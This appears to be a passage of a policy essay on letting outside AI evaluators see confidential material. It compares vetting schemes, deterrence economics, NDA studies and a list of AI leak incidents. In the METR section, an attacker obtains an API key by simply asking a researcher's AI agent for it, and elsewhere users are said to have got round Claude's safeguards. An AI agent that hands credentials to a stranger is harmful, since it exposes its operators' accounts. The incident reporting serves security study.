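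These institutes can't replace independent evaluators, though. The government decides what they study and publish, and its priorities can change with an election. The government may also be a customer of the company they are testing, or want that company to beat foreign rivals. And vetting does not prevent mistakes like the one the British institute made in July 2026.

### Academics whom the Census Bureau swears in

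The US Census Bureau holds tax and survey records that economists want to study, but federal law forbids it to reveal information about any person or business. Title 13 of the U.S. Code lets the bureau swear in outsiders as temporary staff. An academic with this status, called Special Sworn Status, takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality and faces the same penalties as a census employee for breaking it.

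An outside researcher who wants to use the US Census Bureau's confidential data first submits a research proposal. The bureau considers whether the project would benefit its own programmes, whether it needs non-public data, and whether the results could reveal confidential information about anyone. It then takes the researcher's fingerprints, runs a background check and provides training in data protection. Researchers don't have to be citizens, but foreign nationals must generally have lived in the United States for three of the past five years.

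The researcher gets access only to the files that her approved project needs. She typically works in one of the secure data centres at universities and Federal Reserve banks, on terminals that connect to the bureau's computers and can't save data locally. Before she can take out a table of results, the bureau checks that nobody could use it to identify a person or firm. The bureau does not judge whether her conclusions suit it, and her paper normally carries a notice that they are her own. Disclosing confidential data can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

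This scheme avoids most of the problems with clearances. It admits foreigners, is designed for individual projects, and leaves academics free to disagree with the agency that vetted them. A government could adopt a similar scheme for AI by letting an institute such as CAISI swear in outside evaluators. It might not need a new statute, since agencies can already appoint temporary "special government employees", whom the Trade Secrets Act would probably cover.

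The Census Bureau's practice of hiding individual companies would cause trouble for AI evaluators. The Bureau does this because economists mostly want to know about whole industries, but an AI evaluator wants to tell the public about one company, and her report would lose most of its value if it could not identify the developer. An AI version of sworn status would have to protect specified facts, such as the model's architecture, and leave her free to name the company and describe its failures. It would also have to strictly limit who may withdraw her status, or it would have the same political problem as clearances.

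### Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens

American biologists go through a different check before they work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. Their laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department and name the people who need access. Each person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which does a "security risk assessment". The agency that registered the laboratory then approves or refuses access. Approval lasts up to three years.

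The FBI mostly checks each person against a list of disqualifications that Congress wrote. A felony conviction, illegal drug use or a dishonourable discharge rules someone out. So does being a national of a country that the US government considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident. Other foreigners can qualify. Suspected links to terrorism or a foreign intelligence service can also bar someone. These require more judgement, but nobody weighs the applicant's whole character as an adjudicator would for a clearance.

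A short list of disqualifying acts makes vetting more predictable and harder to use against critics, but it misses dangerous people who have done nothing on the list. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. The government later required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents to assess employees' suitability before giving them access and to keep watching for signs of trouble afterwards.

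A person legally barred from possessing these germs can go to prison for up to ten years for having one, and someone who passes one to an unregistered person faces up to five. The scheme does not stop scientists from publishing what they learn, though their grant terms may.

Model weights resemble a pathogen in that the danger comes from possessing a copy. A check similar to the one for people who handle pathogens would make sense for the few outsiders who can copy weights. Congress could authorise the FBI to run it, so developers would learn only whether a person had passed. The check would do much less to protect a training method that an evaluator can remember.

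| | Who vets | Who sponsors | What is punishable | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | DCSA or another agency | An agency or cleared contractor | Disclosing national defence information | The researcher, after government review |
| CAISI employment | The federal government | CAISI | Disclosing trade secrets without authority | The institute |
| Special Sworn Status | Census Bureau | Census Bureau, for an approved project | Disclosing confidential data | The researcher, after a check for identifiable data |
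| Pathogen access | The FBI, with approval by the CDC or Agriculture Department | A registered laboratory | Unauthorised possession or transfer | The researcher, without review under the scheme |

### 750,000 conversations that no researcher read

All of these schemes try to find people who can be trusted with secrets. In 2026 Anthropic instead let outsiders query its data without seeing it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May.

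A researcher in the pilot wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's software, Anthropic Insights, grouped similar answers into clusters, dropped clusters with too few users or conversations, and produced a short description and a count for each of the rest. The researchers received only these descriptions and counts. The Stanford team learned, for example, that in more than half of the conversations in its sample, people had delegated tasks with real consequences for others or results that were hard to undo.

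Background checks matter less under this arrangement because a dishonest researcher has little to steal. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) concludes that a malicious researcher's only real opportunity is to design a study that exposes someone. Anthropic's staff reviewed each design and first ran it on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, to see what the questions would reveal. They also read every cluster before releasing it. Even so, Anthropic picked groups it already had relationships with for the pilot.

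To test the protection, Anthropic gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users. They didn't identify any, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

The publication terms are less restrictive than those in OpenAI's supplier agreement. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish any findings, including ones inconvenient for the company. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, and gave reasons. The redacted clusters described how users had got round Claude's safeguards, which it makes sense to hide from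 attackers but which a safety researcher may well have most wanted to see.

Researchers can't easily catch mistakes when they can't read the conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong, and the results will exaggerate the harm. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Testing on WildChat helped only partly, since people use Claude for different things than those in WildChat. The pilot also left out business customers, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run.

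OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and the AI research group EleutherAI earlier demonstrated a version in which the outsider writes her own code. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an evaluator wanted to know whether a private set of more than 200,000 training documents mentioned certain biological agents. She wrote a search program and tested it on fake data with the same structure. EleutherAI read the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected the roughly 60 it flagged, and returned a summary.

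The evaluator had more control over the method here than in Anthropic's pilot, but she still needed to know how well it worked. For a common soil bacterium, 79% of the documents her search returned were relevant, but for RSV, a respiratory virus, only 11% were. She knew this only because EleutherAI could compare her results with a list of documents whose contents it already knew, which a commercial developer may not have.

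Both projects let the developer trust the researcher less, but require the researcher to trust the developer more. Anthropic drew the samples and ran the software, so the outside researchers could not confirm that it had left nothing out. OpenMined lists the same problem among those it still has to solve. Cryptography may eventually help. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer, could prove to both sides which program ran on which data. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Until then, an auditor with access to the raw data could repeat a few of the queries, but would need the kind of vetting that the researchers avoided.

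## When the threat of punishment prevents a leak

Lawsuits, prison sentences and lost access can prevent a leak only if the researcher thinks about them beforehand. Economists describe her decision with a simple model. Let *b* be what she would gain from leaking, *p* the chance that someone catches and punishes her, and *s* the severity of the punishment, in the same units as *b*. Her expected penalty is *p* × *s*, and she refrains if this exceeds *b*.

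Suppose a competitor offers a researcher $200,000 for a training method. She thinks she has a 5% chance of getting caught, which would cost her $2 million in damages, legal fees and lost earnings. Her expected penalty is $100,000, so she expects to profit from the leak. If the penalty tripled to $6 million, or her chance of getting caught tripled to 15%, the expected penalty would rise to $300,000 and she would turn the offer down.

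In the model, deterrence depends on what the researcher believes, so a developer won't deter leakers with monitoring that nobody knows about, even if that monitoring is excellent and may catch them.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

In the example, tripling *p* has the same effect as tripling *s*. Most research on crime, however, suggests that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. A cautious person might still fear a small chance of ruin more than a larger chance of a moderate loss, which would make severity the better deterrent for them.

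The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of deterrence going back to the 1960s and found the evidence for certainty of punishment "far more convincing and consistent" than the evidence for severity, the Death Penalty Information Center reports. Specifically, he concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the legal consequence that follows. Durlauf and Nagin found overwhelming evidence that deterrence works in a range of contexts, but little evidence that harsher punishment adds much to it. In its summary of another of Nagin's essays, the National Institute of Justice says that even draconian punishment deters poorly if people think they are unlikely to be caught.

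One likely reason is that a researcher whom a developer exposes as a leaker may lose her job and her colleagues' trust, whatever a court does later. Suppose that $1.2 million of the $2 million in the example comes from exposure and only $800,000 from legal penalties. Tripling the legal penalties raises the total to $3.6 million and the expected penalty to $180,000, so the leak is still profitable. Tripling the chance of getting caught triples the expected loss from both, so the expected penalty is again $300,000. Damages beyond what she owns also add no deterrence.

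The speed of punishment also affects deterrence. In a review of how people's estimates of risk affect their behaviour, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last as deterrents. Trade-secret prosecutions are slow. Linwei Ding began uploading Google's files in May 2022 and was sentenced in September 2026. A developer can cancel an outside researcher's keys within hours, so the threat of losing access may deter her more than its severity alone would suggest.

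Much of the research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime and the police. AI researchers usually have more to lose than a typical offender and may plan further ahead, so the severity of a penalty could matter more to them. But severity should still deter little when the chance of being caught is slim, because a researcher who is sure nobody will catch her has no reason to care how large the penalty is.

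### Raising the chance of getting caught

To punish a leaker, a developer has to notice the leak, trace it to her and prove enough to act. Suppose it notices half of all leaks, traces a fifth of those, and punishes the leaker in half of the cases it traces. A leaker's chance of being punished is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If the developer kept better records and could trace three fifths of the leaks it notices, the chance would triple to 15%, the same proportional increase as in the first example, without any change in the law or the contract.

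If every researcher has her own login, an investigator can start with the people who opened a document shortly before it leaked. A developer can also give each reader a copy with slightly different wording, so that a quoted sentence shows which copy it came from. Neither method helps much when a researcher describes from memory a technique that everyone on the project knew.

A leak is easier to trace when fewer people know the secret. An investigator can interview six people in a day, but a leaker who is one of 600 can expect to avoid being identified. Each new person who learns the secret might leak it, and also makes leaking a little safer for everyone else. This makes it hard to protect a release date with threats once engineers, marketing staff and suppliers all know it. But after a leak from a group of six, at least some innocent people will be under suspicion, and they may be the only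 ones who can finish the work.

Governments also struggle to identify leakers. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of how the US government handles leaks to the media, Pozen (2013) notes that many people may know about a single classified programme. Journalists also piece stories together from several conversations, so there may be no single leaker to find. But a former Defense Department official told Pozen that many leakers are not so hard to identify. He cited a book by the journalist David Sanger that described meetings very few officials had attended.

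### A dozen prosecutions in 96 years

The penalties for leaking classified information are severe, but the US government has seldom imposed them. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media from 1917, when the Espionage Act was passed, to 2013. Eight of them were under President Obama. The count depends on which cases one includes, and he thought the true total might be twice as high.

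Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department. In those five years, the FBI opened 26 investigations into leaks from the intelligence agencies and identified suspects in 14, more than half of the leaks it investigated but only about 8% of those referred. Pozen estimated that, over a longer period, fewer than 0.3% of the leaks that agencies had referred or officials had documented publicly led to indictments. He thought the rate for all leaks was probably far closer to zero.

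If *p* were 0.3%, deterring someone from a leak worth $200,000 to her would require a penalty of about $67 million, which very few officials could pay.

Workplace penalties seem to have been rare as well. An executive order requires agencies to punish every knowing, wilful or negligent disclosure of classified information. But government auditors who looked at 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 found no sign that anyone had been removed from a position of trust. The government has not published totals for these penalties, and Pozen found that officials also punish leakers informally, out of public view.

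The government rarely punishes leakers, and the usual explanation is that they are hard to catch. Pozen thinks this is incomplete, because the government has chosen not to use many of its tools for catching them. The Justice Department rarely subpoenas reporters, for example. President Reagan planned to use polygraph tests more and have officials report their conversations with journalists, but he dropped the plan after three weeks of protest. Senior officials also leak to promote their own policies, and strict enforcement would make that harder.

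An AI developer could weaken its own threats in the same way. If its executives tell reporters about unreleased models to build excitement, evaluators may doubt that the developer would punish them for doing the same.

Some administrations have tried to make leaking riskier. According to The Intercept (2021), Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in August 2017 that his department had more than tripled its active leak investigations since January and that referrals from intelligence agencies had "exploded". The rise in referrals could mean that officials were leaking more, or that agencies were reporting more of the leaks they found, so his figures can't show whether the investigations deterred anyone.

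Pozen's most useful finding for AI developers is that the threat of a civil lawsuit, including one over a broken NDA, has kept many former officials from publishing memoirs but has had very little effect on anonymous leaks. The government knows whom to sue over a memoir because the author's name is on the cover.

The developer will almost certainly identify an outside evaluator who breaks her NDA in a report under her own name, but her risk of being identified may be only a few percent if she gives the same facts to a reporter anonymously. The NDA therefore deters open publication much more than secret disclosure, even though open publication gives the developer a chance to ask for redactions first.

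### 209 American spies

The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied espionage since the 1980s. Its most recent report in the series, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most passed secrets to a foreign government, but the sample also includes people who leaked to the media or stole trade secrets.

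When they began, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. About a third of those without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had access to classified information. Because people with clearances are the ones with secrets to sell, these figures don't show that clearances fail often. Estimating a failure rate would require comparing the 138 with the millions of Americans who have held clearances.

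Herbig also recorded each person's only or main motive, grouped by when the espionage began.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please someone such as a lover or relative. Many people had several motives, and Herbig acknowledges that choosing the main one from public records was subjective. Even so, a model based only on money would be wrong about roughly half of the sample.

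Espionage worked out badly for most of these people. Of the 172 whose payment is known, 94 received nothing, and about half of them were caught before they could pass on any information. In the most recent group, 63 of the 66 people whose sentences are known went to prison.

Interviews with convicted spies help explain why they risked punishment. Project Slammer, a US intelligence programme, interviewed 45 of them between 1985 and 1998, for an average of 14 hours each, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*. Fischer's *Espionage* summarises the findings from the first 30. None had taken a position of trust intending to spy. They turned to espionage later, sometimes years later, typically during a personal crisis such as mounting debt. Many said they had seen almost no chance of a co-worker noticing and reporting them.

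The accounts convicted spies give in interviews fit PERSEREC's explanation that many damaging spies held high-level clearances because people change after they have been vetted. However, convicted spies may prefer to describe themselves as people who went astray, and an agent planted by a foreign service might refuse an interview. A crisis can also change whether someone thinks a leak is worth the risk of punishment. A researcher who would have refused $200,000 when she joined a project might accept it two years later to avoid bankruptcy.

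Colleagues can raise the chance that a leaker is caught. In Herbig's data, tips account for a little over a quarter of the known ways authorities detected spies, though authorities often keep their methods secret. Fischer argues that a workplace where people are known to act on warning signs is itself a deterrent. He also thinks co-workers should offer help to someone in trouble, and some convicted spies said they wished somebody had stepped in.

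A foreign intelligence service can lower a spy's chance of getting caught. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) analysed an earlier set of 117 spies. Fischer reports that 44% of the volunteers in that set were caught in the act, compared with 7% of those who were recruited. Professional training may explain part of this gap. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, practised polygraph tests with Cuban trainers and reported to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest in 2001. A researcher who emails a rival company to offer it a secret has no such training.

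Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both leaked despite holding Top Secret clearances. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its files in 2013 and revealed his name within days. He expected to be identified and avoided prison by staying abroad. He wanted a public debate about surveillance, and probably no penalty would have stopped him. Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He gained so little from leaking that even a small expected penalty should have deterred him, if he had considered it.

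### How different leakers respond to a penalty

Someone who leaks for money can weigh the payment against the risk of being caught. The developer can raise that risk by improving its ability to trace leaks, and can reduce the likely payment by limiting access so that the person has less to sell.

The benefit to a researcher who leaks out of conviction is hard to measure in dollars. If she believes that publication will save lives, she may accept a prison sentence and even think that it will draw attention to her warning. A developer or government can still reduce *b* by giving her a better alternative. Suppose getting her warning heard is worth $200,000 to her, and reporting to a regulator she trusts would achieve three quarters of what she wants. Leaking would then be worth only $50,000 more to her than reporting, so the original expected penalty of $100,000 would deter her. This works only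 if she expects the regulator to act and the law protects her for reporting, and the law often does not protect outside researchers.

Government officials leak for many smaller reasons as well. In a classification Pozen describes, the political scientist Stephen Hess thought the most common motive was probably ego. Other officials want to please a reporter, settle a grudge or influence a policy. Someone who hints at a secret to feel important gains little, so a modest chance of losing her access may stop her if she thinks of it in time. An angry researcher is harder to deter because she may count damage to the developer as a benefit.

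Someone who is being coerced weighs the legal penalty for leaking against the coercer's threat. If a foreign agent threatens her family, she may leak however severe the penalty is. Harsher penalties can also give the agent more power over her. Suppose a researcher passes on one harmless-looking document and the agent then threatens to expose her unless she supplies more. The more severely the developer would punish the first leak, the more she has to fear from exposure. Lenient treatment for people who report an approach early would weaken the agent's power. Coercion is probably rare, since it was the main motive for only five people in Herbig's sample, all of whom began spying before 1980.

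A penalty may make a careless researcher more careful, but it may also lead her to hide a mistake. METR's log of slips and near misses, for example, would be much less complete if staff expected to be fired for each entry. A developer can punish choices that make accidents likely, such as keeping secret files on a personal laptop, and treat prompt reports of accidents leniently. It would then have a better chance of cancelling a leaked key before anyone used it.

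### What studies of NDAs have measured

The best evidence on whether NDAs change behaviour comes from laws that weakened them. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studied three states that stopped employers from using NDAs to silence workers about unlawful conduct. After the laws passed, workers' average online ratings of their employers fell by about 5%. Workers also wrote more negative reviews and made more complaints to federal agencies.

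In the version published in 2026, Sockin and colleagues argue that the legal risk of breaking an NDA makes workers less willing to share negative information. This hurts job seekers, who can't tell which employers to avoid, and good employers, who find it harder to stand out. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* reports that most private employers in the United States use NDAs or non-disparagement agreements, so the effect could be widespread.

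*Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that laws restricting NDAs led to substantially more workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster after states limited NDAs.

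| Study | What it measured | Did it count leaks of secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Sockin and colleagues | Employer reviews and complaints to agencies | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers | No |
| deHaan and colleagues | Workplace conditions and time to fill vacancies | No |

The first two studies measured mostly lawful speech. The third comes closest to measuring job moves, but it measured how quickly employers fill vacancies, which doesn't show whether the new employee came from a rival or brought any secrets. There seems to be no comparable study that counts leaks before and after a change in trade-secret law or workplace penalties. Such a study would be difficult because companies don't notice every leak and have reasons to hide the ones they find. The DTSA also took effect in every state at once, so there are no unaffected states to use for comparison.

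These results show that contracts can deter people from criticizing an employer, but the same contracts might not stop someone from selling a training method.

### Deterring critics before thieves

Under this model, an NDA might silence a critic but fail to stop a thief. Suppose an evaluator wants to criticise a developer using only public information. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer will accuse her of using confidential knowledge and that the dispute will cost her $2 million, so her expected penalty is $20,000. The public may benefit greatly from her criticism, but she would gain perhaps $5,000 in reputation, so she stays silent. The researcher with the $200,000 offer still leaks, because the expected penalty is only $100,000.

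Tripling the penalty would deter the thief but also raise the critic's expected penalty to $60,000. Better tracing would raise the thief's risk and might lower the critic's, because the logs could show that she had never opened the file in question. A developer that wants to stop leaks without silencing lawful criticism should therefore improve its records before it increases its penalties. It could also state in the contract what evaluators may say without permission, which would reduce the critic's risk without making theft safer.

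A developer could object that nearly all the evidence about spies and leakers comes from people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop. Successful deterrence leaves no visible case. If one of 500 outside researchers leaked, nobody could tell from the public record whether the threat had stopped 19 others who were tempted or whether the leaker was the only one tempted.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't show that the penalties work. Unnoticed leaks are also missing from the record, which would make deterrence look more effective than it is. Sagar (2013), replying to Pozen, doubted that anyone could evaluate the overall consequences of the government's lax enforcement, partly because so many other factors affect the outcome.

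Developers could get better evidence by changing one measure at a time. For example, a developer could review file access every week on all its evaluation projects, but tell only the researchers on a randomly chosen half about the weekly reviews. If those researchers opened fewer files that their work did not require than the others did, the warning would probably be the reason. Opening an unnecessary file is not a leak, but it happens often enough to measure.

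## What has leaked from AI developers, and through whom

AI developers rarely have to tell the public about a leak. Most cases become public because a reporter finds out, the leaker announces it, or the company chooses to describe it. The table lists ten cases from 2023 to 2026. It leaves out the engineers Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li, whose cases went to court.

| Who had access | What bound them | What escaped | How it came to light | Penalty |
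|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers whom Meta approved to use LLaMA (2023) | A noncommercial licence | Model weights | Someone posted them online | None announced |
| A customer of Mistral with early access (2024) | Terms not public | Weights of an older model | Someone posted them online | None announced |
| Two OpenAI researchers (2024) | Employees' duty of confidentiality | A planning document, according to one of them | An internal investigation | Dismissal |
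| Artists testing OpenAI's Sora (2024) | A duty not to disclose confidential details | Use of an unreleased video model | The artists announced it | All early testers apparently lost access |
| Surge AI, a contractor (2025) | Terms not public | Instructions for work on Anthropic's models | A reporter obtained the files | None reported |
| Anthropic itself (March 2026) | Not applicable | Details of an unreleased model | Fortune reported it | None reported |
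| A METR researcher (March 2026) | METR's security policies | A key to public models, which a thief used | METR noticed the extra use | None reported, though METR revoked the researcher's access |
| A contractor for Anthropic (April 2026) | Terms not public | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | A source told Bloomberg | None reported |
| Nobody, but attackers probed METR's systems (May 2026) | Criminal law only | Nothing sensitive, METR believes | A tip-off and a bug report | None reported |
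| Three OpenAI researchers (autumn 2026) | OpenAI's policies on sensitive information | Disputed | An internal investigation | Dismissal |

The only people in the table publicly known to have lost their jobs were OpenAI employees. No developer seems to have announced a lawsuit against an outsider in any of these cases.

### Copies and logins that people passed on

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies but did not publicly name the leaker. The licence gave Meta grounds to sue, but it first had to identify the leaker, and the posted weights didn't show who had shared them because recipients had identical copies.

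A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked in January 2024. Mistral had given it a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access, and the company announced no lawsuit. The employee may never have signed anything with Mistral, in which case only the customer was bound by a contract. Mistral could hardly have run background checks on everyone who worked for its customers.

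In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the day Anthropic announced the preview, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group used that person's login. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that they then guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

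The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. These reports mention no penalty for the contractor.

A background check would probably have missed the contractor, since belonging to an online forum is no sign of dishonesty. An NDA would normally forbid lending a login. Trying a new model seems not worth even a modest risk of a lawsuit, but the contractor may not have thought about that risk or may have expected nobody to notice. Anthropic could have prevented this more reliably with a login that worked only on approved devices and opened only the models the contractor's job required.

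There is no public sign that anyone sold LLaMA, the Mistral model or access to Mythos. Ding's theft from Google was more clearly for gain, and the threat of prison did not deter him. A check on his outside interests might have stopped him, but prosecutors said he had hidden them.

### Disclosures that the leakers defended

On 26 November 2024, artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it on Hugging Face, with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). They complained that OpenAI had asked hundreds of artists to find errors without fair pay, and that it wanted to approve every video before anyone posted it (The Decoder, 2024, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*).

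The artists' page sent each request to OpenAI's system, so OpenAI kept control of the model. The company blocked access after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024).

OpenAI said that testers only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details secret during development. By that account, the artists knew the rule and broke it in public. A background check would not have predicted this, because their complaint was about the testing programme. OpenAI might have had grounds to sue, but a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the artists' protest over unpaid work. OpenAI apparently cut off every early tester's access, which stopped the leak but punished artists who had followed the rule. Paying the testers might have prevented the protest for less money than any legal threat.

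OpenAI's dismissals are harder to classify because the company and the researchers disagree about what the researchers did wrong. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the firings followed an internal investigation. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reports that it was unclear what they had leaked.

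According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner later said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. If so, he probably did not think of it as a leak, and a harsher penalty would not have deterred him. A rule requiring staff to have drafts cleared before sharing them outside the company would have been more useful.

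The three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 also defended their contacts with outsiders. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also claim in the letter that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they deny being the source of a press article about OpenAI's new model architectures.

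Jasmine Wang's case seems to be about access more than disclosure. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. If she is right, OpenAI could have prevented the problem by removing her access once she no longer needed it. Hurel and colleagues list access that stays open too long among their seven risks, and this case suggests that the risk applies to employees as well as outsiders.

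OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once. It also said it tolerates "good-faith mistakes", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

If the researchers knowingly committed the alleged violations, the threat of dismissal failed to deter them, but if they thought they were doing their jobs, they needed clearer rules rather than a threat. Mowshowitz reports that their letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A stricter background check would have done little, because nothing in the public accounts suggests that any of them had a suspicious history.

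### Files left open to anyone

Surge AI hires gig workers to help train AI models. In 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that Surge had used in its work for Anthropic. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that the workers could use and more than 50 that they had to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

Surge had left the spreadsheet and many other documents about this work on Google Drive, where anyone with the link could open them. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reports that Surge locked the documents shortly after Business Insider asked for comment. Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that Surge had created it (Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*).

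A background check on Surge's staff would not have prevented this apparent accident. An NDA would have helped only if, like OpenAI's supplier agreement, it covered material the contractor wrote itself, because Anthropic could not have marked a file as confidential without knowing about it. The risk of a lawsuit might have given Surge a reason to check its sharing settings, but a ban on files that anyone with the link can open would have been simpler.

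The exposure was also useful to the public. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, whose main sites were on the approved list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement letting Anthropic train on their data.

Developers make similar mistakes themselves. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) revealed that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model, later known as Mythos, where the public could access them. Fortune compared this with two leaks through Apple's website, one of which revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Neither stricter vetting of outsiders nor a tougher NDA for them would have prevented any of these leaks.

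### Two security incidents at METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer. The system held a key to METR's account for public models, and the researcher had deliberately put it on the internet behind a Google login. But the app, which the researcher had used AI to write, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the site could get in.

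METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then got the key by asking one of the researcher's agents for it, and added another key to be able to return. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. That figure is the credits' commercial value and not a direct loss, because the model's developer had given them to METR for free (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

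METR did not notice sooner for several reasons. Its ordinary tests use a lot of computing, and tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious error messages that staff had got used to them. Its internal dashboard did not show every user when requests were hitting the usage limit. METR was not paying for the credits, so it received no bill that could have alerted it. It also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

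Once METR realised that the extra use was not part of an evaluation, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultant, confirmed METR's findings and looked for further damage. METR then clarified its rules about putting company keys on personal machines, introduced a formal security review for apps that researchers want to put online, and added spending alerts where it could.

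A background check would not have predicted the researcher's mistake. The attacker had signed no NDA, and METR has not publicly named anyone it could sue. The damage stayed small because the researcher had no access to non-public models, so the stolen key worked only on models that anyone can pay for. If it had given access to an unreleased model, the thief could have collected a great many of its answers in three weeks.

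In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, tried large numbers of login details, and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack.

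Around this time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts also had a security flaw. Its database query tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug could expose unpublished results, and METR had accidentally included some sensitive model data in the database. METR took the tool down early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

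The attackers had tried the tool briefly, but they did not return to it after METR restored it. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have needed to discover the bug, find the right files and download them without triggering any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. After investigating both incidents with its consultants, METR believes that the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either. METR has an interest in reassuring the developers it works with, but its account is more credible because METR disclosed embarrassing mistakes that the public might never have heard about.

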